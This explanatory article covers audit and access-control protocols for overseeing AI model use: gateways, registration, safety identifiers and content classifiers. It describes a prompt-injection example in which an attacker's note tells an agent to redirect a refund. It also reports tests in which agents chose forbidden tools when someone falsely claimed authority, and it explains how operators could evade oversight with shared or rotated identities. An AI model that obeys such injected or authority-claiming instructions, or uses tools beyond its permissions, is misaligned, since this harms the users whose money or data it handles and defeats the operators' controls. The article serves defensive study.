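# Audit and access-control protocols for central oversight of AI model use

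## What does central oversight of AI model use involve?

Under central oversight of AI model use, one body decides which software may send requests to an AI model and on what terms, and can later find out what that software sent. This is practical because the most capable language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, mostly run on computers that their developers or cloud platforms control. Other companies' products reach these models over the internet, and whoever controls the point where a request arrives can count it, refuse it or keep a copy. Most oversight methods are much less effective for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, because there is no central point that every request must reach.

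Central oversight of AI model use involves four parties. The authority oversees use, and can be the model's provider, an organisation supervising its own staff, a cloud platform or a state. The model host runs the model and returns its answers. An application is software that sends requests to the model on behalf of its users, and an end user is a person or organisation using that application. One company can fill several roles. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is both authority and model host when an outside firm builds a product on its models.

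*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) uses "deployer" for whoever operates an AI system and serves it to users, which can include both the model host and the application's maker. Distinguishing the two helps with oversight because the maker usually knows who the application's users are, while the host may know only which application sent a request.

### One request from end to end

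In a hypothetical example, three unrelated companies make a health-advice app, a coding tool and a tutoring app. All three products use the same model and together send it a million requests a day.

| Application | Declared purpose | Requests per day |
|---|---|---|
| Health-advice app | General information on symptoms and medicines; no diagnosis, no doses | 100,000 |
| Coding tool | Writing and repairing software | 700,000 |
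| Tutoring app | School mathematics and science | 200,000 |

Before launching the health-advice app, its maker registered it with the authority, giving the company's name and the purpose listed in the table, and received an API key in return. An API (application programming interface) is a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another and receives replies. An API key is a long secret string that the application sends with each request, much as a person types a password. Anyone who copies the key can use it, so it shows only that the sender has the key.

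An end user asks the app whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. To this question the app adds its maker's standing instructions (keep to general information, suggest a pharmacist, give no doses) and perhaps the earlier conversation, then sends it all to the API. Most of what the model receives is therefore text that the end user never typed and probably never sees.

The bundle first reaches a gateway, a server through which all requests to this model must pass. The gateway's software looks up the key, confirms that it belongs to a registered application in good standing, and checks that the application has not used up its daily allowance. It may also scan the text for signs that the request falls outside the declared purpose. If the request passes these checks, the authority's software attaches a permit stating that the request may go ahead.

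A permit is often a token, a piece of data that its holder presents as proof of authorisation, usually with an expiry time. (These tokens are unrelated to the word fragments, also called tokens, that language models read and write.) The host uses cryptographic tags (message authentication codes or digital signatures) to confirm that nobody forged the permit. It then runs the model and returns the answer to the app, which displays it.

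Meanwhile the gateway adds an entry to a log, a file that records events in order. The entry gives the time, the application and the decision. It could also hold the full text of the request and the answer, but in this example it holds only a hash of each. A hash is a short value computed from data. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can reverse the calculation to recover the text, but someone who guesses the text can confirm the guess by hashing it, which is a weakness when messages are short and predictable.

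Some weeks later a pharmacist complains that the app has been recommending doses. An auditor pulls the app's log entries, asks its maker for the stored conversations, and recomputes the hashes to check that the maker has not edited the conversations. They show that the maker rewrote the app's standing instructions in the spring and dropped the rule about doses, so the authority suspends the key.

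The authority can register applications before any use, check each request before the model answers it, and examine the log afterwards. These steps differ most in volume. In the example, registration happened three times, while the pre-request check happens a million times a day, or about twelve times a second on average. Software therefore has to do nearly all of the checking, and a check that wrongly refuses one request in a thousand turns away roughly a thousand people daily. The authority can audit as many exchanges as it can pay staff to review. If a reviewer needs two minutes per exchange, reading one in a thousand takes about 33 hours of work each day, which requires at least four full-time staff.

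### Refusing and recording

A protocol is an agreed sequence of messages and checks between computers. An access-control protocol can block a request, while an audit protocol records use so that somebody can act later. If the authority objects to a request and the answer still reaches the end user, the arrangement is an audit protocol.

The theory of refusing access goes back to the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what that would take. Anderson's panel worried less about outsiders than about malicious users who already have legitimate access and write programs to get beyond it. A registered application whose maker has bad intentions is in the same position.

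The panel's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user may do. One can picture the list as a grid, with users and programs down the side, the things they might reach along the top, and the permitted actions in the cells. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the comparing:

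- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

These conditions are hard to meet. Anderson applied them to a commercial Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system was working on the program's behalf, which broke the rule that every access must be checked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the conditions either, because it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

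Both failures have counterparts in the oversight of AI models. Suppose the authority in the example exempts the coding tool from checks because its maker is reputable and its traffic is heavy. By Anderson's reasoning, the coding tool is then part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard as the gateway. The size condition is harder to meet. Looking up a key in a list of registered applications takes little code, which engineers can test thoroughly, but judging whether a paragraph amounts to medical diagnosis usually takes another machine-learning model, which nobody knows how to test completely. The reference monitor is therefore a good standard for checking identity and permission, but the check on content will probably fall short of it.

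Anderson also deliberately left some problems out. The scheme assumes that the system has identified each user correctly and that the lines between user and computer are secure. Those were modest assumptions for one computer in a guarded building, but when three companies send requests over the internet, identifying users and securing the lines are a large share of the difficulty.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) contains the classic statements of refusal and recording. Its principle of "complete mediation" requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. The paper adds that a system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check must update that result when permissions change. Otherwise, a gateway that had cached its approval of the health-advice app would keep admitting the app after it was suspended.

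"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) uses the term "compromise recording" for reliably recording that a breach has occurred instead of preventing it. The paper compares this to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in but the damage will show. It considers the method of limited use in computers because a clever intruder can repair both the damage and the records. Cryptographic methods for protecting logs have since weakened that objection but not removed it.

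Even with better records, an audit can come too late to prevent harm. If the health-advice app recommends a dangerous dose, the harm may follow within hours, and an auditor who finds the entry three weeks later can only protect later users. Refusing a request can prevent immediate harm, but as Chan and colleagues point out, real-time monitoring catches only what the monitor can recognise on the spot. Their example is an AI system that screens and hires job candidates for a company, where bias might become visible only across many decisions or many companies. On a smaller scale, the rewritten instructions in the health-advice app could also go unnoticed if each answer, taken alone, resembled ordinary pharmacy advice. An authority that wants to address both kinds of harm therefore needs both audit and refusal.

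A system can still refuse requests without keeping records. Chan and colleagues compare a messaging service that deletes harmful messages as they pass with one that stores everybody's conversations. They note that some cloud providers offered certain customers language models with no logging, provided that automatic abuse monitoring stayed on. Google's version, however, kept logs for 72 hours.

### Where the authority can stand

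A central authority can route requests through its own systems, issue permits for requests it doesn't handle, or receive logs from the model host. This choice determines how much the authority sees and what stops working when its systems fail.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a central authority that sits in the path of every request. A financial-services company built a gateway between its own software, which included hundreds of applications already in production, and the models of several outside vendors. Each business application holds only an internal credential tied to its registration. The gateway holds the vendors' real credentials, attaches the right one to each request, and never returns it to the application. An application that tried to bypass the gateway would therefore have no credential that the vendor accepts. This meets Anderson's condition that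 every access goes through the check, as long as no team obtains its own vendor account. However, the gateway adds some delay to each request and is a single point of failure. In the invented example, an hour's outage would cut off all three applications and block about 42,000 requests at the average rate.

An authority that sits beside the request path decides whether a request may proceed but does not relay it. Internet engineers worked out this arrangement well before language models existed. Vollbrecht and colleagues (2000) distinguished agent, pull and push message sequences in *AAA Authorization Framework*. In the agent sequence, the authorising server passes the request on itself, so it stands in the path. In the pull sequence, the user contacts the service directly, and the service asks the authorising server for a decision before responding. In the push sequence, the user first obtains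 a ticket from the authorising server and then presents it to the service. A model host using pull must ask the authority about every request, or about twelve times a second in the example. Push lets an application fetch permits in advance and can keep working through a short outage, but a permit issued in the morning may still be valid after the authority changes its decision at noon.

Whether a central authority carries requests or only rules on them can depend on configuration. *aiAuthZ* (2026) presents a gateway for AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal with little supervision by opening files, running commands and using online services. By default, the gateway only returns a verdict, allow or deny, before each action, and other software carries the action out. In an optional mode, the gateway forwards permitted calls itself. The default is lighter, but it fails if the model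 host ignores a denial. An authority that only returns verdicts may also see very little of each request. It could approve a request based on a hash and a declared purpose, without reading the text, in which case it is approving the application's description of the request.

An authority behind the host receives only logs, so it adds no delay and its failures do not interrupt answers. It cannot refuse the current request, but if it also controls registration, it can block later requests by cutting off the application that sent it. It relies entirely on whoever writes the log for its information.

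### From publication to access

Until about 2020, AI researchers who worried about misuse mostly debated whether to release a model and how much of it to release. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed asking instead how people should be able to use a model that its developer keeps. Shevlane argues that a model is both a tool and information, stored in a file that people can copy. A developer can therefore let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the file.

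Withholding part of the information about a model works badly compared with providing access through an API. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they were concerned about offensive output. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and could use the full model. Released information also spreads beyond its first recipients, and the developer cannot take it back. API access avoids these problems because the developer can monitor use, change the rules and close accounts.

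Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. OpenAI sorted proposed applications into those it considered generally safe, those it disallowed and those it judged case by case. It was likely to approve a chatbot confined to mathematics questions but not an open-ended one. Because OpenAI could see incoming prompts, it could in theory compare an application's actual use with its declared purpose, as in the case of the health-advice app, and notice if a mathematics chatbot had become something broader. OpenAI stopped registering applications in November 2022, according to the change history in its *Usage policies* (2026), and has relied on monitoring since.

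Under structured access, the developer makes the decisions, although Shevlane suggested in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that a neutral third party might take them over or that governments might rule out some applications. Chan and colleagues considered oversight by everyone who handles an AI agent's traffic, so that it would not depend on the model host alone. They proposed identifiers, which show that an agent is involved in an exchange and possibly which one; real-time monitoring, which flags or blocks behaviour as it happens; and activity logs. For example, an agent's request to an airline's booking system might include an identifier, which would let the airline refuse agents without certain security guarantees or keep its own records. Chan and colleagues presented these measures as options to study, without calling for immediate adoption, and warned that governments or companies could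 use them for surveillance.

### Who acts as authority today

Central oversight most often falls to the model's provider. OpenAI monitors use of its models, reserves the right to withhold access and hears appeals. Since 20 November 2026, it has also required prior approval for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, bars their use in certain regions, and that an update in force since 12 November 2026 clarifies which people and businesses the restriction covers.

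Organisations act as the authority over their own staff and software, as the financial-services company does with its gateway. The company has no authority outside the organisation, but inside it can be stricter than any vendor. For each request made on a person's behalf, it checks that person's current position in the hierarchy. Cloud platforms act as the authority when they host models for customers and monitor for abuse.

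States have mostly not overseen individual requests to AI models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the computing-power thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a US executive order since revoked and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that they all attach duties to training a model, not to using it. To approve or log individual requests, a state would therefore need its own gateway or a law requiring providers to check and record requests on its behalf.

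## Who has to register, and what does registration prove?

Registration is the source of everything the authority knows about a sender beyond the fact that it holds a valid API key. Governments and companies use the word for recording four different things: a model, an application with its declared purpose, the legal identity of the application's operator, and an end user. Knowing one tells the authority little about the others. For example, a state could hold a detailed file on a model without knowing anything about the products that call it, and a provider could hold a scan of an operator's passport without knowing what the operator's software does.

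| Subject of registration | What the registrant submits | Who checks it | What results | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer's name, model size, training details, test results | A state regulator | A filing number or an entry in a register | The regulator withdraws it |
| Application | Operator's name, declared purpose, safeguards | The provider or a regulator, mostly by reading the form | An approval, often tied to an API key | The authority suspends the approval, or the purpose changes |
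| Operator's legal identity | Government ID, company records, ownership | The provider or a verification company | A verified account | The provider closes the account or a later check fails |
| End user | A pseudonym that the application makes up | Usually only the application | A label on each request | The model host blocks the label |

### Models

Registering models mainly helps states, which may otherwise learn of a new model only when its developer announces it. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), a submission to the US government, includes a section on registration and licensing for highly capable models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Developers would report each model's architecture and size, and the computing power and data used to train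 it. The design is modelled on registries in other high-impact industries and aims to protect trade secrets and limit paperwork. A regulator could use such a registry to find out which developers to contact after an incident, but the registry would hold no information about products built on the model, such as the health-advice app.

China has separate procedures for models and for the applications that call them. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. An application that only calls an already filed model through an API goes through a lighter procedure at the regulator's local office. Its operator must then display the model's name and filing number in the product.

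The regulator counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, and 105 applications or features that had registered locally during that year. The second figure is probably low because the procedure was new, since applications should far outnumber models. The filing number links a product to a model that the regulator has assessed, but it is public, and a dishonest operator can copy it from a competitor's website. It is useful only if somebody looks it up and confirms that the product calls that model.

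### Applications and their declared purposes

OpenAI's rules for registered applications grew more detailed, according to the changelog of its usage policies. In February 2021 the company clarified that it did not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts. A few weeks later it added detailed requirements for the uses it judged case by case. In March 2022 it reorganised the rules around a procedure called App Review, and in June it divided applications into categories with requirements for each.

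OpenAI then dropped the procedure in two steps. From 25 October 2022, developers still submitted their applications but no longer had to wait for approval, as long as they followed the policies. On 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI stopped requiring registration and said it would look for violations with automated and manual methods.

The changelog gives no reason, but the rule about tweets suggests one. A reviewer who has to separate acceptable copywriting tools from unacceptable tweet generators needs a rule for every kind of product, and developers keep inventing new kinds. The October change had also removed much of the point of reviewing, because developers could launch before hearing back. Submissions no longer prevented anything and served mainly as a record.

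When OpenAI dropped registration, it lost the ability to compare a product's traffic with its declared purpose. Through monitoring alone, the company can show that a request breaks a general rule, such as the ban on developing weapons. It is more difficult to show that a mathematics tutor has begun to give medical advice, because nobody has told OpenAI that the product is a mathematics tutor. The company could often guess this from the standing instructions sent with each request, but an operator can write those instructions to mislead it.

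OpenAI still reviews the purpose of a small set of uses. Its October 2025 policy required approval for national security and intelligence work, and the version in force since November 2026 adds law enforcement. OpenAI may also grant particular partners exceptions to other prohibitions, based on who the partner is, the proposed use, and the accompanying safeguards and compliance commitments. The approval covers only that partner and use, under those conditions.

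Microsoft has likewise kept registration for services it considers sensitive. Under its Limited Access policy, a customer who wants facial recognition, for example, fills in a form, selects a use case and may use the service only for that purpose. This service is open only to customers who work directly with a Microsoft account team, and Microsoft may ask them to verify their details again. When Microsoft first offered OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, it required registration for all of them. It later required the form mainly from customers who wanted to loosen the content filters or switch off abuse monitoring, where a false declaration could do more damage.

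The European Union's AI Act requires providers of many "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to register them in an EU database before putting them on the market. Each entry lists the provider's name and contact details, the system's intended purpose, its status and the countries where it is available. Most of the database is public. Systems for policing and migration go into a restricted section, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for the high-risk rules, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone them to December 2027.

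Providers enter the information in the EU database themselves and have to keep it current. For most kinds of system, they also assess compliance themselves. Unlike with App Review, nobody needs to approve the entry before the product goes on sale. The entry also produces nothing that a model host could check automatically, so if a hiring tool sends a request to a language model, the host will not know whether the tool is in the database unless someone looks it up.

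### Approval for intermediaries

Four years after dropping registration, OpenAI brought back prior approval, this time for services that let outsiders call its models directly. It published the policy on 21 October 2026, and the policy has been in force since 20 November. The typical service covered is a model router, which gives customers one key and one format for reaching models from many companies and passes each request to the relevant company.

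Routers are a problem for a model host because they hide individual users. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business news site, explains that a router's customers commonly share one upstream key. OpenAI then sees a single caller, and if one customer misuses the model, it can act only against the shared key. The commentary also relays from OpenAI's announcement that some protections are trained into the model and go wherever it goes, whereas monitoring, abuse investigations and human review depend on the systems and people around it. A router can leave out these external protections.

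Approved intermediaries therefore do part of the oversight. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reported that they must have safeguards as strong as OpenAI requires, investigate suspected misuse, deal with any problems and align enforcement between services. The last duty might require an intermediary to treat like cases alike in all its own products. 虎嗅网 understood it more broadly, to mean that a user banned by one intermediary should not be able to continue at another. That would require intermediaries to recognise the same person, which the identifiers they currently send often don't allow.

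Under OpenAI's policy, a product does not need approval "solely because" it uses an OpenAI model for its own features. None of the three applications in the running example would need approval. The rest of the usage policies still apply, as EconoTimes pointed out.

Because of the word "solely", a product that uses the model for its own features still needs approval if its maker also gives third parties direct access to the model. The coding tool's maker, for example, would need approval if it began selling customers keys that let their own programs call the model. The financial-services company with a gateway for its own applications is probably outside the rule, since the gateway serves the company itself. A chat app that offers twenty models and adds almost nothing of its own is harder to classify, because its users reach the models nearly as directly as a router's customers do.

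The published policy does not specify what an intermediary has to submit, how long approval lasts or how OpenAI renews it. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) adds that existing agreements continue to apply, including any permissions they expressly grant, so some intermediaries may already have had the permission they needed. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI promised to base enforcement on documented behaviour and risk, and to reconsider a restriction when changes in behaviour, commitments or safeguards resolve the original concern. It gave no details of the procedure, so an intermediary that loses approval knows roughly what it would have to show but not who decides or how soon.

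### Who operates the account

A declared purpose is more useful if the authority can find the person who declared it. Providers have increasingly asked for proof of identity, particularly for their most capable models. In 2025 OpenAI introduced organisation verification for API customers who want to use certain advanced models. Someone at the organisation presents a government-issued ID from a supported country, and the same ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Anthropic has also asked some Claude users for a photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, through an outside verification company.

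An ID check cannot enforce Anthropic's regional restrictions. EconoTimes reported that they cover any entity incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, and any entity controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there. Checking a passport takes minutes, but finding out who controls a company can mean tracing shareholdings through several countries, some of which do not publish them. A Singapore firm with a Singaporean director would pass an ID check but still break the rule if its majority owner were in an unsupported region. Anthropic will often have to rely on what the customer declares, at least until something prompts an investigation.

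A provider can fully verify a customer's identity and still not know what the customer intends to do. OpenAI treats these as separate questions when it controls access to models with strong hacking skills. Its *Cybersecurity checks*, part of its developer documentation, describes a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Approval for one level of access, Daybreak Blue, covers only a particular person or service using a particular model through a particular product, in a particular workspace or project. A further level, Daybreak Red, needs separate approval, and neither a verified identity nor Daybreak Blue access is enough to get it.

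Those limits also make a stolen credential less useful. OpenAI checks which organisation and project a request comes from, so knowing a model's name is not enough to gain access. For GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates "Critical" for cybersecurity risk, customers must also list the network addresses from which they will send requests. A thief with a copied key would have to send requests from one of those addresses. The limits create administrative work, however. If a security firm moves its approved work to a new project or another model, it may need approval again, and a provider could hardly repeat such approvals for every maker of a tutoring app.

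### End users behind a pseudonym

The model host usually has no direct relationship with the people who use an application. If the health-advice app has 25,000 users and one of them keeps asking how to make a nerve agent, the host sees dangerous requests arriving under the app's key. Without further information, it can only allow them, refuse them one at a time, or cut off all 25,000 people.

OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that applications attach a safety identifier to each request, a label that shows which user the request is for. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to create the label by hashing a username or email address, so that it stays the same for each person without directly identifying them. For visitors who have not logged in, the application can send a session ID instead.

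OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes software that sorts incoming requests by risk. When an identifier looks suspicious, OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs further checks. If the request passes, the user sees only a delay. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken the rules, it blocks the identifier, and later requests carrying it return an error. At the time of writing, the documentation mentions such restrictions for risky biological and chemical activity.

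If an application sends no user identifiers and its traffic repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. The cybersecurity rules are similar. OpenAI may suspend an entire organisation that has no identifiers, but if each user has one, it may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review.

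Mistakes are harder to undo in biological and chemical cases than in cybersecurity cases. A customer who wants cybersecurity access back before a seven-day suspension ends can contact support, but for biological and chemical blocks, OpenAI states that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". If OpenAI wrongly blocks a toxicology student, the health-advice app can restore the student's access by assigning a new identifier, but OpenAI cannot distinguish this from an attempt to protect a real offender.

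The application decides which label goes with which person, and the host cannot independently check. A dishonest or careless application could send a new random label with every request, so that no user ever builds up a record, or put one user's requests under another's label. OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. It also recommends that applications require a login, and notes that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk further, but the application carries out all of these measures.

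The host can look for implausible patterns, such as the health-advice app sending 100,000 requests in a day under 100,000 different labels. But an app that lets visitors try it without logging in would legitimately produce a similar pattern, since each visitor gets a new session ID. The operator's own interest is probably the better protection. Accurate labels keep one person's misuse from shutting down the product, and false labels do little to protect the operator, because the whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations. This gives a business that wants to keep its account a reason to label accurately, but it does little to deter one that expects to lose the account and has others ready.

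Some requests reach the model provider through an intermediary, and intermediaries treat the labels differently. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a gateway that passes an application's label on to whichever provider serves the request, whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. If one provider fails, the gateway sends the same label to the next. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* says that OpenRouter, a large model router, mixes the label into a hashed identity of its own and never forwards the original. A person who used one application through both services could therefore appear to OpenAI as two unrelated users.

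OpenRouter also lets organisations register end users by adding a label for each one to a list, but this creates no login or credential. Deactivating an entry does not stop requests that carry its label, so the organisation has to refuse that user's requests itself. Requests without a label share a single identity for the whole account, so a block that one person triggers can affect everyone.

These differences matter for the broad reading of OpenAI's rule, under which a user banned at one intermediary would also be banned at others. If every application hashed email addresses the same way, one person would have the same label everywhere, and a host could connect that person's activity in a health app with their activity in a coding tool. Anyone with a list of email addresses could also hash them to find out whose label it was. Each application can prevent both by mixing its own secret into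 the hash, but then a ban applies only within that application. The developer documentation recommends hashing but does not specify a method, so applications choose their own, and a host cannot count on recognising a user banned in one application when they use another.

虎嗅网 saw a related conflict at b.ai, a router that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun (孙宇晨) launched in May 2026 and that had over two million users by early July. Its customers can log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. 虎嗅网 considered this incompatible with OpenAI's demand for accountability, so that b.ai would have to change fundamentally or give up OpenAI's models. Anonymity alone need not be the obstacle, because a blockchain address is stable and would work as a safety identifier. But anybody can create another address in seconds at no cost, so blocking one achieves very little.

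### Duplicate accounts and changed purposes

Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack, after John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Douceur showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, a system can almost never rule out that one party is posing as many. Central oversight of AI models has such an authority, but it can vouch only for what it has checked. Checking that each account belongs to a real person or company does not establish that different people control the accounts.

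OpenAI's ID check lets one ID verify one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year, so an operator with ten cooperative employees could verify about forty without forging anything. The limit is a serious obstacle for someone who wants ten thousand accounts, but hardly matters to someone who wants a dozen. An operator can also avoid it altogether by buying verified accounts from strangers.

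According to 虎嗅网, resellers already pool accounts that they have registered in bulk, stolen or bought at a discount, and divide single subscriptions among several customers. An authority that counts use per account would therefore mistake one operator with many accounts for many customers, and several people sharing a subscription for one. A harmful project spread over forty accounts might stay below the warning level on each of them, and a shared account might exceed it although none of its users has done anything unusual.

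Registration can still deter abuse by making a suspended account harder to replace. An operator who needs a genuine ID, a registered company and two weeks of review to get a new account has more to lose from a suspension than one who can easily sign up again under a new identity. How much this deters depends on what the operator gains from the abuse. It would probably stop most people who want to resell cheap access at a small margin, but would matter much less to a state intelligence service, which can set up companies and issue its own passports.

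A false or outdated purpose is harder to deal with, because the operator can be who it claims to be. When the health-advice app's maker dropped its rule about doses, its key still worked and its registration stayed the same, since neither depended on the app's standing instructions. An honest company can let its registration go out of date without noticing when one team fills in the form and another changes the product.

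The authority can narrow the gap by tying approval to a particular project and model, as OpenAI does for cybersecurity, or by asking operators to confirm their details periodically, as Microsoft may do. A narrow approval limits what else the operator can access, but the operator can still change what it does within the approved project. Periodic confirmation reveals a change only at the next confirmation date, and only if the operator answers truthfully. If confirmation is yearly, an operator that changes its product on a random day has six months on average before the authority asks.

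## What can be checked before a request reaches the model?

When a request arrives, the gateway can identify the application, look up its status and limits, compare the request with the declared purpose and screen the text for dangerous content. It then allows the request, refuses it or refers it to a person. Following this order saves money because looking up a key takes a few milliseconds at most, and the gateway can refuse an application that the authority has already suspended without having a classifier (a machine-learning model that sorts text into categories) read its message.

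Identity and status checks follow fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same result. Purpose and content checks usually need a classifier, which estimates what a text means and is sometimes wrong.

### Identity, status and limits

Without reading the message, the gateway can confirm that a key or permit is genuine and then check the application's registration and allowance, whether the application may use the requested model, and whether the end user's label, if there is one, is on a list of blocked users.

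The software for these checks can be very small. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes a program of about 160 lines that decides whether an AI agent may take a particular action. The agent presents a token listing what it may do. The program checks that the token is genuine, has not been revoked and belongs to this agent, then applies its limits. One decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and the program rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells an access-control product built on the same principles, but they measured a separate demonstration program. Engineers could plausibly test 160 lines completely, as Anderson's reference monitor requires, although the program depends on an operating system that is far larger.

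Most of the delay in checking a request comes from fetching records. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) reports timings for a gateway that controls which tools AI agents may use. Verifying an agent's credential typically took 0.047 milliseconds and applying the permission rule took 0.002, but the database query took about 1.4. The whole check had a median of 1.5 milliseconds, and one request in a hundred took more than 4.4. Everything ran on a single machine, so these figures exclude network delay. A message from London to New York and back takes roughly 70 milliseconds, so the location of the authority's servers can matter much more than the speed of its software.

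### The declared purpose

A fixed rule can enforce part of a declared purpose. At registration, the maker of the health-advice app could submit a hash of the app's standing instructions, and the gateway could compare it with a hash of the instructions in each request. The gateway would then have detected a mismatch on the first request after the maker dropped the rule about doses. The check would inconvenience honest makers, who often revise their instructions and may insert the date or the user's name, both of which change the hash. A dishonest maker could evade it by leaving the registered instructions unchanged and adding contrary ones to the text that follows.

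Any further check requires a person or program to interpret the request. The authority can then catch requests that are plainly out of place, such as asking the health-advice app for software repairs, but it can't know whether an ordinary question will get an improper answer. A parent who asks the app how much ibuprofen to give a six-year-old has not broken any rule, because the app is supposed to reply by suggesting a pharmacist. Only the answer can violate the app's declared purpose, and the model has not produced it yet.

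A system can limit the role of judgement by having a model describe the request and letting fixed rules decide what to do about it. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for AI agents. In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. While reading her transactions, the agent finds a note in which an attacker, Eve, tells it to send the money to her instead. Before the agent can make a payment, a language model answers five set questions about it, each with a short list of permitted answers. The questions include whether the user wants an action at all, whether the action is risky, and whether the user's request justifies the details. For a payment to Eve, the answer to the question about the details is "misaligned", and a fixed rule blocks any action with that answer. The system also refuses if the model returns an invalid or incomplete answer.

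In tests with two language models and five standard types of attack, the system blocked every malicious action, and its decisions were 31% more consistent than those of a language model that judged each action directly. The attacks came from an existing benchmark, so an attacker who knew the five questions might do better. Most of the authors work at Huawei.

The same approach would work for checking requests against a declared purpose. For the health-advice app, a model could label each message by whether it concerns health and whether the user is asking for a diagnosis, and the authority could write a rule for each combination of labels. If the gateway refused a harmless message, an auditor could see whether the model had mislabeled it or the rule was too strict.

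### Written instructions or an outside check?

A simpler approach is to write an application's limits into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. Uppala tested how well this works for tools, the outside services an agent can operate, such as a payment system.

The test used 507 tools from services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and 200 tasks. In each task, the tool that best fitted the request was one the agent was not allowed to use. For example, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an agent meant for data analysis to override the access controls and pay an urgent refund. Each model faced the tasks under three conditions:

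- It saw permitted and forbidden tools together, with no guidance.
- It saw the same tools, with written instructions that named the permitted ones and prohibited all others.
- A proxy, a server between the agent and the tools, removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it.

| Model | Chose a forbidden tool, no guidance | Written instructions | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
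| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because a model can't select a tool that isn't on its list. The proxy checks again when the agent tries to use a tool, in case the agent names one it was never shown. The results for explicit prohibitions are more informative, because these still failed in 4% to 37% of cases, depending on the model. Claims of authority worked particularly well on Claude Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and in 22% with written instructions.

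These rates probably overstate how often agents would break the rules in practice, because Uppala required the models to pick a tool and they could not decline. A separate test allowed declining and used 100 requests that no permitted tool could fulfil. With written instructions alone, Claude Haiku used no tool in 99% of those cases. The study also tried only one wording of the instructions, and all three models are small and well behind the best available in late 2026. A newer model might follow the same instructions far more reliably, but an authority would have to test each model to find out.

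Across 140 permitted requests, the proxy raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% with written instructions to 82.1%, but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy blocked no permitted action, so the differences came from how the models responded to a shorter list of tools. The proxy relies on an honest issuer of credentials and an accurate list of tools.

An outside check works this well because each tool is separate and has a name. An authority can use the same method to control which models, databases and services an application reaches. It has no comparable way to remove advice about doses from a language model, so it still needs a classifier to check what an application and a model write to each other.

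### Screening the content

Some requests are unacceptable from any application, such as one for help with making a nerve agent. Classifiers can screen for these requests, but they are often language models themselves, so running them takes a noticeable fraction of the computation the main model uses. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons increased computation by 23.7%, and that their successors add about 1%.

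*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic made the saving. In Anthropic's first design, a small classifier read everything and passed about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one that used three times as much compute. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the two-stage arrangement uses an average of 1/3 + 1/10, or about 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so Anthropic looked there for further savings and replaced it with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model computes anyway as it processes the text.

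Only whoever runs the model can use the probe, because nobody else has access to the internal activations it reads. A state or company with its own gateway in front of someone else's model would need a separate classifier. The probe also starts working only after the request has reached the model. Anthropic's system monitors the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway, so much of the system is not strictly a pre-request check. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its safeguards add little overhead, and it calculated the 1% figure for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a large and expensive model. For a smaller model, the larger classifier would probably increase computation by a higher percentage.

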